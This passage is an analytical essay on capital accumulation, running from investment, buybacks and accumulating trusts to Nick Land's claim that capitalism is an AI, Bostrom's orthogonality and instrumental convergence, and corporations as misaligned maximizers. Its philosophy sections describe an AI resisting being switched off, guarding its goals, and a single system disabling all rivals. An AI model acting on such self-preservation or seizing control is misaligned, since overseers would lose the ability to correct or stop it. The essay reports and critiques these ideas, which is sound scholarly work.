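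China has also had trouble selling what this investment produces. The International Monetary Fund's staff report *People’s Republic of China* (2026) links state-led investment financed by debt to weaker productivity and excess supply in some export industries. Foreign customers bought part of the excess, and the report estimates that China's current account surplus was 3.3 per cent of national income in 2025. MERICS's *China Overcapacities Monitor*, updated in October 2026, reports that a record 23.8 per cent of Chinese firms were making losses. Rhodium Group's *China’s Economy* finds that spending on fixed assets from July to November 2025 was 11 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. Official national income figures still showed investment adding to growth in the third quarter, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

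Luo and Kinugasa attribute much of the high household saving to policies such as the reform of state-owned enterprises. A worker who loses a secure job with a state firm has a good reason to save for illness and old age. Millions of people saving for such reasons could push a country's investment past the point where it does them any good, even if none of them wants capital as a final end. Xu, in *Why curbing investment can backfire in China*, warns that when people consume too little, growth can drift away from its purpose of improving their lives.

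A government can correct this if it wants to. *Dynamic Efficiency Redux* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows in a model that when the interest rate is below the growth rate, active fiscal policy can increase consumption and make the economy more efficient. For example, the state could pay larger pensions so that people need to save less for old age.

### Companies that keep their profits

National accounts combine firms that pay out nearly everything with firms that pay out nothing. Abel and colleagues also found that money flowed out of American nonfinancial companies, on balance, in every year from 1953 to 1985. The yearly outflow was about 5 to 14 per cent of their market value, counting interest and taxes as well as dividends.

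Large companies have since paid out even more of their profits by buying back their own shares. In *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014), the economist William Lazonick found that 449 large American companies spent 54 per cent of their profits from 2003 to 2012 on buybacks and another 37 per cent on dividends. In 2024, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices, companies in the S&P 500 spent about $943 billion on buybacks and $630 billion on dividends, out of operating profits of roughly $2 trillion.

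So most large American companies are not pure accumulators, but their shareholders may reinvest the payouts instead of consuming them. If a pension fund uses a £1 million dividend to buy shares in a new company, the money leaves one firm and becomes capital in another. The fund, rather than the first company's managers, has decided to keep accumulating.

Managers may prefer to keep cash that shareholders would be better off receiving. Michael Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defined free cash flow as the cash left over when a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Managers who keep this cash can make the company bigger, which gives them more power, usually more pay, and more promotions to offer their staff. For example, the managers of an oil company with £100 million to spare may drill new wells that would return 4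 per cent, even if shareholders could earn 8 per cent elsewhere at the same risk.

Jensen's main example was the American oil industry after prices rose in the 1970s. Companies had plenty of cash and kept spending heavily on exploration even when the industry needed to shrink. Some bought businesses they knew little about, such as department stores. Jensen thought debt could restrain managers, because a company that misses its interest payments can go bankrupt, while one that cuts its dividend only displeases its shareholders. Takeovers could also remove managers who refused to pay out cash to shareholders. The accumulation Jensen describes has strong motivational dependence, since managers expand the company for the sake of their own pay and position.

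It is hard to tell how common such waste is. Geerolf quotes the economist John Campbell, who showed that one measure of the cost of capital implies that American companies "destroyed stockholder value by retaining and reinvesting earnings". Campbell called this implausible and took it as a sign that the measure was wrong. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that the same investment was profitable on average if investors expected a lower return.

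Shareholders who want their money can also go to court. By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had built up a huge surplus, and Henry Ford wanted to build more factories, cut car prices and stop paying special dividends. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. In 1919 the Supreme Court of Michigan ordered a dividend of more than $19 million, though it let the expansion go ahead. Ford then bought out the other shareholders, so nobody outside his family could demand a dividend. American tax law also discourages hoarding, with a 20 per cent tax on profits a company accumulates beyond the reasonable needs of its business.

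Companies that escape these pressures may still not last. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, in *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared within roughly a decade, whatever their industry. An old company was about as likely to disappear in the next year as a young one.

Many of these companies disappeared because another company bought them, so their capital may have outlasted them, with the factories still making money for the new owner. But a company's rule about reinvesting usually ends when a buyer takes over, so the short lifespans are good evidence that few such rules last.

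Old companies are poor evidence on their own. If half of all companies disappear every ten years, about one in a thousand will last a century through luck alone, or about 24 out of 25,000. A historian who interviewed only those 24 might conclude that their cautious habits had preserved them, even if many of the companies that failed had the same habits. To test Dutta and Radner's model, in which firms that pay out less survive longer, we would need to compare what the surviving and failed companies paid out before the failures.

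### Fortunes left to grow

Some people have tried to keep a fortune from being spent by putting it in a trust, whose trustees must follow the founder's instructions. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left his family about £100,000. The rest of his estate, land worth about £5,000 a year and more than £600,000 in other property, went into a trust. The trustees were to use the income to buy more land until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. They would then divide the fortune among the eldest male descendants of his three sons.

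One estimate put the eventual sum at over £14 million. Thellusson's family asked the courts to overturn the will, but the judges upheld it because English law already allowed people to tie up property for the lifetimes of people living at the time. The last of the descendants whose lifetimes set the trust's length died in 1856, and in 1859 the House of Lords decided who should inherit. The heirs received little more than Thellusson had left.

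Writers usually blame the lawyers, who were paid from the estate through decades of litigation. The choice of investment probably mattered too. An estate of £700,000 growing at 5 per cent would have reached about £12.5 million in 59 years, but only £4 million, before any fees, at 3 per cent, a more likely return on land.

Before the outcome of Thellusson's will was known, Parliament passed the Accumulations Act of 1800, which did not apply to his will but prevented anyone else from copying it. In most cases, trustees could now accumulate income only during the founder's lifetime, for 21 years after the founder's death, or while a beneficiary was under age. England relaxed this rule in 2009. Most new private trusts there may now accumulate income for as long as they last, up to 125 years, but charitable trusts may generally do so for only 21 years, presumably because the public loses if a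 charity never spends its money.

In a 1789 addition to his will, Benjamin Franklin, whose maxims Weber quoted, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at 5 per cent to young married tradesmen who had completed an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century, after which he expected it to reach £4,061,000. The city and its state would divide that sum.

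When the 200 years ended in 1990, Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. Franklin's target of £4,061,000 would have been about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day, so Boston reached more than a quarter of it and Philadelphia about an eighth. Inflation had also made each dollar worth far less. Some borrowers did not repay, and fewer young tradesmen qualified for loans as factories replaced workshops. Boston did better partly because its managers put much of the money into other investments.

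Even so, both funds lasted as long as Franklin had intended. They were small enough not to alarm anyone, the cities had a reason to protect them, and Franklin had let each city spend most of the money halfway through. The funds were never meant only to accumulate, since Franklin wanted them to help tradesmen and pay for public works. By fixing the dates for spending the money, he avoided the tailor's mistake of always waiting for more.

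In the middle of the twentieth century, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, put a few million dollars into trusts that would accumulate most of their income for 500 to 1,000 years. At the end, the money would go to the state of Pennsylvania, which could then abolish its taxes. In the meantime, the Unitarian church would receive a small part of the income. At 4 per cent a year, $1 million would grow to about $329 trillion in 500 years.

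The trusts never came near such a sum. In 1979 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld a ruling that accumulating for so long was unreasonable, and the trustees had to pay the income to the church every year. The money has since supported, among other things, the church's work with poor women and workers in India. The trusts survived, but the accumulation stopped because living people had a claim to the income and a court enforced it.

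These three cases are famous partly because they led to lawsuits or made a good story. Nobody has a list of everyone who left money to grow for a century, so the cases can help us see how such plans fail, but we cannot calculate how often they do. A trust whose trustees quietly spent the money after 30 years, or a family fund still growing in private, would probably not appear in any history. None of the three funds grew large enough to resist the courts, because courts, costs or poor returns limited their growth long before then.

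Companies owned by foundations have done better, and they avoid some of these problems because they make things people want. In 1876 the brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation, which still controls the Carlsberg brewing group and uses its dividends to pay for scientific research. In 1889 the physicist Ernst Abbe set up a foundation that came to own the optical company Carl Zeiss and still owns it, although East Germany expropriated the original works in Jena after the Second World War. Neither founder set a target sum. A foundation has no heirs who can sell the company, and it can let the company keep enough profit to grow.

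American law makes such arrangements difficult. Since 1969, most private foundations have had to limit their holdings in any one business, usually to 20 per cent, and they now have to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 5 per cent after costs and gives away 5 per cent does not grow. Denmark is more permissive. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. However, founders usually hand a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded, so these companies may have been stronger to begin with.

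## Nick Land on capital as an intelligence that seeks only more of itself

A court stopped Holdeen's trusts from accumulating. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks this kind of human control over capital is temporary. In his view, capital as a whole is an early form of artificial intelligence, and its only purpose is to become more capable. He has developed the idea since the 1990s, and in later blog posts he used it to argue against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

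### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have far more of this skill than any person, and its only final goal could still be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, where almost every point represents a possible agent.

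Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also sets aside whether a goal is reasonable. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be brilliant at planning.

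His other thesis is instrumental convergence. He expects agents with very different goals to seek the same means: survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine that calculates digits of pi, for example, needs computers and electricity, and has to prevent anyone from switching it off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic AI drives". These drives can be unlimited even when the goal is small. A machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count if it had no better use for them.

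For Bostrom, intelligence remains a means, and agents may have good reasons not to want more of it. Someone with a reliable adviser may not need to know much, and learning takes time and effort. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom expects intelligence to be most valuable to an agent with fairly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

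He also argues that agents usually have reason to protect their final goals. If a paperclip maker expects its goal to change tomorrow, it should expect to make fewer paperclips. An exception arises when storing or processing part of a goal takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth, which gives the agent reason to delete it. Land needs a much larger exception, in which agents eventually abandon nearly every goal except greater intelligence.

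### Land's argument in steps

Land's essay "Machinic Desire" (1993), reprinted in the collection *Fanged Noumena*, contrasts two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback cancels change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Positive feedback reinforces change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the noise builds to a howl. Land associates social order with negative feedback and capital with positive feedback. He describes AI as "an invader" rather than a research project, and calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself out of its enemy's resources.

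Much of this reads like science fiction, but it has a sober interpretation that doesn't involve time travel. Investors fund a company because of what they expect it to build, so their money can pay for the laboratory that develops a product before the product exists. Land's later essay *Teleoplexy* (2014) makes this point about financial assets, whose prices include forecasts. Together with his blog posts, the two essays give the following argument.

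1. Capital is a positive feedback loop. People divert resources from consumption into machines and knowledge, which produce more resources to divert.
2. In this loop, the means of production have become the end of production.
3. Nature contains no other kind of end. Every final goal began as a useful means that grew out of proportion.
4. Intelligence is the most general means, because it improves all the others and can also improve itself.
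5. An intelligence that works on improving itself will outcompete one that holds back for the sake of some other goal.
6. Selection therefore leads to intelligence that seeks only more intelligence. Capitalism and artificial intelligence are the same process, seen from two sides.

The idea of the feedback loop comes from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who thought that more roundabout methods of production yield more. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week but much more afterwards. *Teleoplexy* presents the reversal of means and ends as a complaint that critics of the modern world have always made, and Land accepts their description without the complaint. He coins the word "teleoplexy" for a purpose that has twisted back on itself, and calls it indistinguishable from intelligence.

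Land's claim about nature comes from his post "Against Orthogonality", which the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land writes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". For example, a taste for sugar helped our ancestors find food, and people now enjoy sweets that do them no good. Pollack finds this account of where goals come from plausible, but he calls Land's further claim, that a search for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success, a statement of faith. How a goal arose also does not determine which goals a person has now, and Pollack points out that if nature has no purpose of its own, people are free to choose any goal they like.

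Land (2014), in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, told a conference that the identity in his title had been his one guiding question for twenty years. He supports it by observing that researchers on intelligent machines and defenders of free markets both describe an order that arises without anyone designing it. He mentions Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, which drew such analogies across many fields. This is evidence of a resemblance, but it doesn't establish that capitalism and artificial intelligence are one process, since separate processes such as a beehive and a traffic jam also organise themselves without a director.

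*Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on Land's thesis, examines what kind of claim it is. Land intends it as an identity, so that "capitalism" and "artificial intelligence" are two expressions for one thing, although it looks like a discovery about the world that experience could confirm or refute. If he is defining his words, the behaviour of actual companies can't be evidence for or against his thesis.

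### What Land takes from Marx and what he reverses

Marx had already described an endless circuit in which competition forces owners to reinvest. Land likewise describes capital as "capitals, at war among themselves", a phrase quoted in 421's *Nick Land*. But Land takes literally the idea that capital is the subject of this process, which Heinrich treated as a paradox hiding a relation between people.

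Land also differs from Marx in expecting no freer society to follow capitalism's self-destruction, because he thinks people have been means to the growth of machines. Marx said in an 1848 speech that he supported free trade because it would hasten the revolution. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land uses this speech as a founding text for accelerationism, the view that political movements should speed up capitalism's transformation of society instead of resisting it. But he treats capitalism's self-destruction as its intensification.

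This required him to give up Marx's explanation of profit. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê asks Land about his debts to economists, and Land answers that Marx unintentionally reduced the labour theory of value to absurdity by working it out so thoroughly. Land sides with the Austrian school, which explains value without that theory. If profit does not have to come from human work, capital could outlast its workers. Arthur denied that an economy run by robots would be capitalist, whereas for Land it would be capitalism without people.

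### A separate goal as a burden

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, restates Land's argument in plainer terms. It accepts that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, and that a highly intelligent agent could care only about making paperclips. It denies only that such an agent is likely to emerge when intelligent systems improve themselves and compete.

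The argument is that a separate final goal is a burden. An AI that makes paperclips has to learn enough physics and economics to defeat its rivals, and as its picture of the world changes, it has to keep working out what "paperclip" means. Humans recognize paperclips on sight, but a mind that thinks in terms of particles and fields would have to translate the concept into those terms. It must also keep caring about paperclips after it learns that this goal was an accident of its training, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that directly seek greater intelligence and more options would not have this burden, so they should win a close race.

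How much the burden matters depends on how it grows. If the agent only has to store a definition of its goal, the burden soon becomes trivial. A one-gigabyte description fills a thousandth of a terabyte and a billionth of an exabyte. If the agent has to consult the goal in every decision, the burden compounds. Suppose two agents would each double their resources every year, but the translation work limits one to 1.99-fold growth. After a century, it will have 61 per cent as much as its rival, and after a thousand years less than 1 per cent. The author doesn't estimate the size of the burden, and an agent could avoid most of it by postponing its goal, as the hospital fund did when it tied with the pure accumulator.

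The post replies that selection also tests whether an agent's motives survive reflection and surprises, which a postponed goal might not. It draws on Jessica Taylor's *obliqueness thesis*, a more moderate view than Land's. Taylor argues that an agent's values are not neatly separate from its beliefs, which change as it learns. Some values depend on the agent's concepts, language and limited ability to reason, so they shift as its thinking improves. For example, a child who wants to be good because a ghost is watching will need another reason, or another goal, once she stops believing in ghosts.

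Taylor holds that goals depend partly on intelligence but are not determined by it, and that they need not change in any particular direction. Land claims that they change towards more intelligence. The post offers human history as weak evidence for Land's claim, since desires that evolved for finding food and winning status have led people to build rockets and particle colliders. But it also lists monasteries, animal welfare, fictional characters and "people ruining their lives over chess". These examples support Taylor better than Land because they show human goals developing in many directions.

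### A single early winner, and the ants

The author concedes that a thin goal need not survive competition forever if it "just needs to win once". A paperclip maker that improves quickly enough might disable every rival before selection has time to act. The author calls this the real crux, but replies that such a winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it cannot foresee.

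This reply gives the winner a reason to remain intelligent but none to stop wanting paperclips. Once it has no rivals, it can also bear the burden. A critic of Land's posts on LessWrong made a similar point about selection in general: a world government could in principle decide to prevent certain outcomes, much as a body can have an immune system good enough to resist infection. It is uncertain whether anyone could keep such control for long, but the possibility shows that selection need not lead where Land says.

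In the comments on the 2026 post, one reader objects that ants are very successful without being clever, and that small software agents might likewise overwhelm more intelligent ones by being fast, numerous and varied, since they could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt one another's useful tricks. The author answers that ants are not competing with us to rule the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That may be right about ants, but it addresses a different kind of success. Selection favors whatever leaves more copies or gathers more resources, and controlling everyone else is only one way to do that.

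Another reader imagines a system that is expert at making paperclips but poor at training the other systems it relies on. Such a system might do great damage before losing to more capable agents. A third reader agrees with the post but has trouble making its claim concrete enough to bet on. The author lists results that would count against the claim, such as models keeping their original training targets as their understanding of the world changes, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence. Both would make good experiments, but the post reports no results from either.

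### From useful to wanted for its own sake

Every capable agent could seek intelligence without any of them wanting it as a final end. Most households need electricity, but hardly any want it for its own sake. Land tries to close this gap by claiming that, in nature, means turn into ends when selection exaggerates them. But this describes how some ends arose in animals that could not plan far ahead, whereas Bostrom's agents pursue intelligence because they understand its uses.

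In the discussion below the post, its author says that means are likely to become ends, and that the difference between them breaks down at the limit. If the claim is only that the agents would behave identically, it holds until one of them has a chance to build what it wants.

A company that wants to grow and one that wants intelligence for its own sake would also act differently when intelligence costs more than it earns. Suppose both are robot makers with £20 million to invest. A research project would make either company cleverer but save it only £15 million, while a new factory would bring in £25 million. The first company builds the factory. The second funds the research and ends up £10 million behind. Selection for wealth would favour the first, because it treats intelligence as a means and stops buying it when the price is too high.

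A defender of Land can answer that nobody knows in advance which research will be profitable. A company that pursued knowledge for its own sake might discover something that a rival focused on profit would never have looked for. This is the best argument for treating intelligence as an end, since curiosity may work as a rule of thumb where calculation fails. But the advantage of curiosity then depends on how often speculative research succeeds, which differs between industries and periods. And a rival that aimed only to make paperclips could follow the same rule of thumb as a means to that end.

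Land also argues from a thought experiment rather than from competition. In the original version, well known in AI safety, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he opposes killing now. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land calls the desire to take it the "will to think". Anyone who argues for refusing relies on thought to do so and, in Land's view, has already accepted thought's authority over every other value.

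This confuses relying on something with wanting it above all else. A traveller who uses a map to get home isn't travelling for the sake of the map. Gandhi can likewise use his reason to protect his opposition to violence, especially from a change he cannot predict. In *Book review*, Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2024) reports that Land also thinks those who refuse the pill are likely to lose to those who take it. If so, the case for taking it depends on competition after all.

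### Measuring intelligence without a task

The regress objection to seeking mere capacity applies to intelligence too. If one new design proves theorems better and another negotiates better, an agent's choice between them depends on what it wants to do.

The problem also affects the argument about burdens. A paperclip maker has to keep its concept of a paperclip stable as its picture of the world changes. An agent devoted to intelligence has to do the same with its concept of intelligence, which is hardly easier to define in terms of particles and fields. So the supposedly unburdened rival has a similar burden, unless it pursues whatever helps it win.

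Land argues in *Teleoplexy* that accelerationism must eventually measure its object "or disintegrate trying". He looks to market prices for a measure, though he admits that turning them into an absolute one is an extreme challenge. A company's share price rises when investors expect it to become more productive, because they expect productivity to bring profits, and profits depend on what customers will pay for. The intelligence of capital, as measured by prices, therefore depends conceptually on the wants of the people who buy and sell.

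He could instead measure intelligence by success in competition. The most intelligent agents would then win by definition, and ants might count among them. The 2026 post has a similar circularity. When a reader asks what would make a future valuable, the answer is that it would contain things the most intelligent agent available judges interesting, but someone would first have to decide which agent that was.

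### Does actual capital behave this way?

In his conversation with Land, Lê defines capitalism by the reversal of means and ends. He says competition compels producers to invest "the vast bulk of their profits" in better means of production rather than spending them on their own consumption. Large American companies don't fit this description well because they pay out most of their profits, although some of their shareholders reinvest the money.

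Land himself gives a stronger reply, that all over the world people spend capitalism's output on other social projects instead of reinvesting it. He says they treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs, an image Marx also used, but Land complains that others keep taking the eggs. He adopts an idea that the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari took from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, that human societies are mechanisms for holding capitalism off. Land says capitalism escaped in northern Italy because the city-states could not agree to contain it. If one city turned away a military engineer, he could sell his invention to its rival. China, by contrast, was extremely good at preventing capitalism, in Land's view, until foreign pressure and internal upheaval weakened its defences.

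This history makes accumulation seem much less inevitable. If rulers can stop it whenever they cooperate, it lasts only while they remain divided. Land also adopts the political writer Curtis Yarvin's point that ordinary property exists by permission of a political authority, and he criticises libertarians for not explaining how capital could secure itself without that permission. So on Land's own view, capital still depends on states, which can redirect its gains and often have.

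Lê answers that politics can slow capitalism down or speed it up but never change its course, and he still trusts "the plan". Land agrees, and compares the problem to Calvinist doctrine, in which people act freely within a future that God has already settled. Evidence can then no longer test the claim, because a company's reinvestment counts as capital at work, while a government taxing that company to pay pensions counts as people temporarily containing capital. Elster objected to the same pattern in explanations that appeal to what capital needs. *Teleoplexy* makes a more careful case, allowing that states or corporations might abort the process and that research might reach a negative conclusion.

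e-flux's *Escape Velocities* makes a more down-to-earth objection, that the best we can now hope for from capitalism is "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". As a complaint about slow innovation, this has aged badly. Land mentions large language models when he concedes that his earlier despair about capitalism's future was overstated. But the companies that built those models sell them to people who want help with their work, their homework or their code. Rapid progress in AI is evidence that capital can produce intelligence, which Land predicted, and weaker evidence that it does so for no one's purposes.

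### Capital leaving its human hosts

Marek Poliks and Roberto Alonso Trillo agree with Land that capital has moved out of the human and into the computer. Their book *Exocapitalism* (2025) describes it as "an algorithmic germ" that could live in people, silicon or a colony of bacteria. In *Lifted AF*, a review of the book, the media theorist McKenzie Wark (2026) writes that they nonetheless find Land's excitement about war and violence embarrassing, and think his supposedly inhuman desires are all too human.

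Poliks and Trillo also explain profit differently from Marx. In their account, value comes from acting as an intermediary and trading on differences, as a merchant does by buying goods where they are cheap and selling them where they are expensive. Workers and factories are then a nuisance that companies try to escape, a process Poliks and Trillo call "lift". A hotel company might sell its buildings and keep the brand, booking data and finance, leaving someone else to employ the housekeepers. The two cite IKEA as a furniture company that is turning into a brand with a logistics and data business, and Boeing as a manufacturer that would rather design aircraft and arrange finance than build them.

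People and governments respond by attaching themselves to the departing capital, a response the book calls "drag". Even food stamps become a stream of small transactions that companies can profit from. Poliks and Trillo think this only helps capital rise further, so that people, once its source, have become irrelevant to it. They suggest capital could even outlive the earth.

Wark admires much of the description but doubts how far lift can go. She writes that the market appears to create value out of nothing when seen from capital's position, as if from a penthouse window above Central Park. In her account, capital looks like a god and the only actor in history when popular movements are weak, but people discover how weak and ordinary it can be when those movements are strong. She notes that Deleuze and Guattari, Land, and now Poliks and Trillo all wrote when working-class movements seemed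 to be in retreat.

The timing may explain why such theories appeal, but it does not refute them. Wark's better argument is that programmers spent a great many hours writing the software that lets a company rise above its factories, and that the factories still exist under other owners. When the book calls a garment factory "feudal", she replies that it is just capitalism. She would add a theory of "endocapitalism", the ordinary production that these companies are trying to escape.

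The hotel example supports Wark's point. After the sale, the brand's accounts may show no buildings and hardly any cleaners, but its fees still come from guests who want a clean bed. The company has moved its costs to another firm's books, but it still depends on guests and cleaners. Capital would be independent of humans only if the fees kept coming without them. Wark is partial too, since she says that to labour everything is labour and that this will always be her side. But anyone can trace a hotel's fees back to the people who pay them, whichever side they take.

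## Markets and corporations compared with AI systems that pursue the wrong goal

A hotel company can treat its guests and cleaners badly even though it depends on them. Many writers who would not call capital an intelligence with its own purpose, as Land does, still compare companies and markets with dangerous AI. Some use AI to warn about companies, while others cite companies as a precedent for AI.

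### Companies as the machine people fear

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) replied that corporations are already such machines. A technology start-up tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors, whatever the side effects. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

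Chiang thinks that the strawberry-picking AI and the company both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. He concedes that the people who run corporations can have insight, but he argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. If the AI stepped back, it would still judge its actions by whether it was growing enough strawberries, while a manager might think of her grandchildren. Chiang wants companies to gain insight and behave better, which is possible only because the people who run them have ends other than profit.

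He also argues that superintelligence is so poorly defined that we could imagine a kindly genie, or a machine that spends all its time proving theorems, as easily as a ruthless maximizer. He thinks technologists imagine the maximizer because they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts that corporations resemble AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objects to using the resemblance as evidence that AI is safe. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. He adds that the worry about AI started with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with Silicon Valley billionaires.

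Several readers defended Chiang by saying the essay is about capitalism and uses AI only as an illustration. That is true of most of it, but Chiang also writes that we don't need to worry about Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Alexander is right that Uber's loans are no evidence for this. Even the theorem prover might not be harmless, since it could prove more theorems by using other people's computers.

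In the talk *Dude, you broke the Future!* (2017), the novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AI's". He points out that they are legal persons, pursue goals, and can replace any employee as a body replaces its cells. Whatever they sell, he says, they share an implicit goal of generating revenue, which is as vital to them as breathing is to mammals.

Stross's comparison with breathing shows only that a company needs a minimum income. People die if they stop breathing, but nobody tries to breathe as much as possible. A bakery that costs £200,000 a year to run must take in at least that much, but its owner may be happy with £220,000. Stross needs something else to explain why a company would seek as much money as possible, such as rivals who keep cutting their prices or shareholders who demand more.

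Stross is more persuasive about how companies change the rules they work under. Carmakers benefited from jaywalking laws, suburban planning and public spending on roads. In the 1960s the British transport minister Ernest Marples oversaw the closure of many railway branch lines while, according to Stross, making a fortune from shares in motorway builders. Marples presumably wanted the money for himself, so this is also a case of motivational dependence. Stross admits that the car industry alone is not a pure maximizer and says we have to include oil, road building and insurance. But these industries have no common objective. Oil companies, for instance, gain from expensive petrol, while carmakers gain from cheap petrol.

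### Systems that nobody fully understands

An internet joke depicts large language models as shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiling mask. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in an essay that markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths too, and Farrell (2023) expands on that essay in *Shoggoths amongst us*. Each takes more knowledge than any person could hold and condenses it into something simple. A maker of car batteries needs to know the price of lithium, but not how miners extract it. A tax official needs only a few entries on a form instead of a family's whole history.

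Language models do the same with text. *On Shoggothim* (Shalizi 2023) calls them recent and still minor members of this older family, and compares them to library catalogues rather than to minds. Farrell says that none of these systems is intelligent or makes choices on its own behalf, although each has tendencies that can't be fully explained by what particular people want.

This claim differs from Chiang's, because a system such as the weather can be impossible to understand without maximizing anything. Farrell does quote an earlier essay in which Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have "an implacable drive" to expand. But we can explain much of that expansion without such a drive. If a village starts selling cheese to a city, the villagers get money and the city gets cheese, so both have a reason to continue.

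Farrell concludes that machine learning will rise up against us no more and no less than markets and bureaucracies already have. This conclusion depends on language models remaining like prices and bureaucratic forms. Developers now use them as agents that carry out long tasks, which prices do not do, so the comparison applies to less of the technology than it did in 2023.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, takes up the idea and lists cases in which "slow AIs" crushed people, including the bureaucracy of the Holocaust and the American use of body counts in Vietnam. Officials who counted bodies were using a bad measure of progress in the war, which is the kind of mistake that AI researchers fear when they choose what to reward, and a better measure might have helped. The officials who organised the Holocaust, however, were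 carrying out what their leaders intended, so a better measure would only have made the killing more efficient.

### What competition can strip away

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) uses the name of an ancient god for traps in which competition makes everyone worse off. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake and each earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste wipes out all their profits. If they all install filters that cost $300 a month, each earns $700. If one owner then switches off his filter, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, nobody earns anything.

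The owners could ruin the lake even if none of them wanted money as a final end and all were saving for their children. But a market differs from a machine with one goal. A single maximizer that owned all thousand farms would run every filter, because that would bring in $700,000 a month instead of nothing. The separate owners fail even to maximize profit, and a law requiring filters would solve their problem.

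Alexander argues that when people compete for one thing, some will find they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who do prosper, and the rest must copy them or drop out. An employer in a highly competitive industry may want to pay good wages, but if her rivals don't, she may have to cut them or close.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) had already applied a similar argument to the far future. It imagines people who exist as software and can copy themselves. To become more efficient, some of them hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, their talking and eventually their decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on thinking for themselves are less efficient and fall behind. The result might eventually be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings in it. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery,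 because jokes, music and friendship no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom argues only that we can't be confident evolution will keep producing things we value. He considers whether music and humour might survive as costly displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, but suspects that advanced beings could hire an auditor to certify their abilities instead. He also distinguishes two ways the people who enjoy life could lose. They might die out, or they might survive with a shrinking share of all wealth, like the spender whose fortune grew more slowly than the pure accumulator's. Bostrom thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster, because these people could have made better use of the resources that others took. This is a value judgement, and a spender who is content with her growing fortune might reject it.

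He suggests remedying this by taxing the efficient but joyless ways of life and subsidising the others. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he argues that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could sustain the policy.

*Moloch Hasn't Won*, thezvi's reply to Alexander, argues that these traps have not taken over. People still have friends, holidays and clean lakes. This is good evidence that competition is usually weaker than in Alexander's examples, but it counts less against Bostrom, who thinks we live in an unusual period. People today have far fewer children than they could support, and no human can copy herself in an afternoon.

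Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, applies the argument to company owners. As in Winter's model, firms grow from the earnings they keep, so Pueyo concludes that firms with no effective owners, or owned only by other firms, would outcompete firms that pay some of their earnings to households. AI that served markets perfectly could then leave even the rich with nothing.

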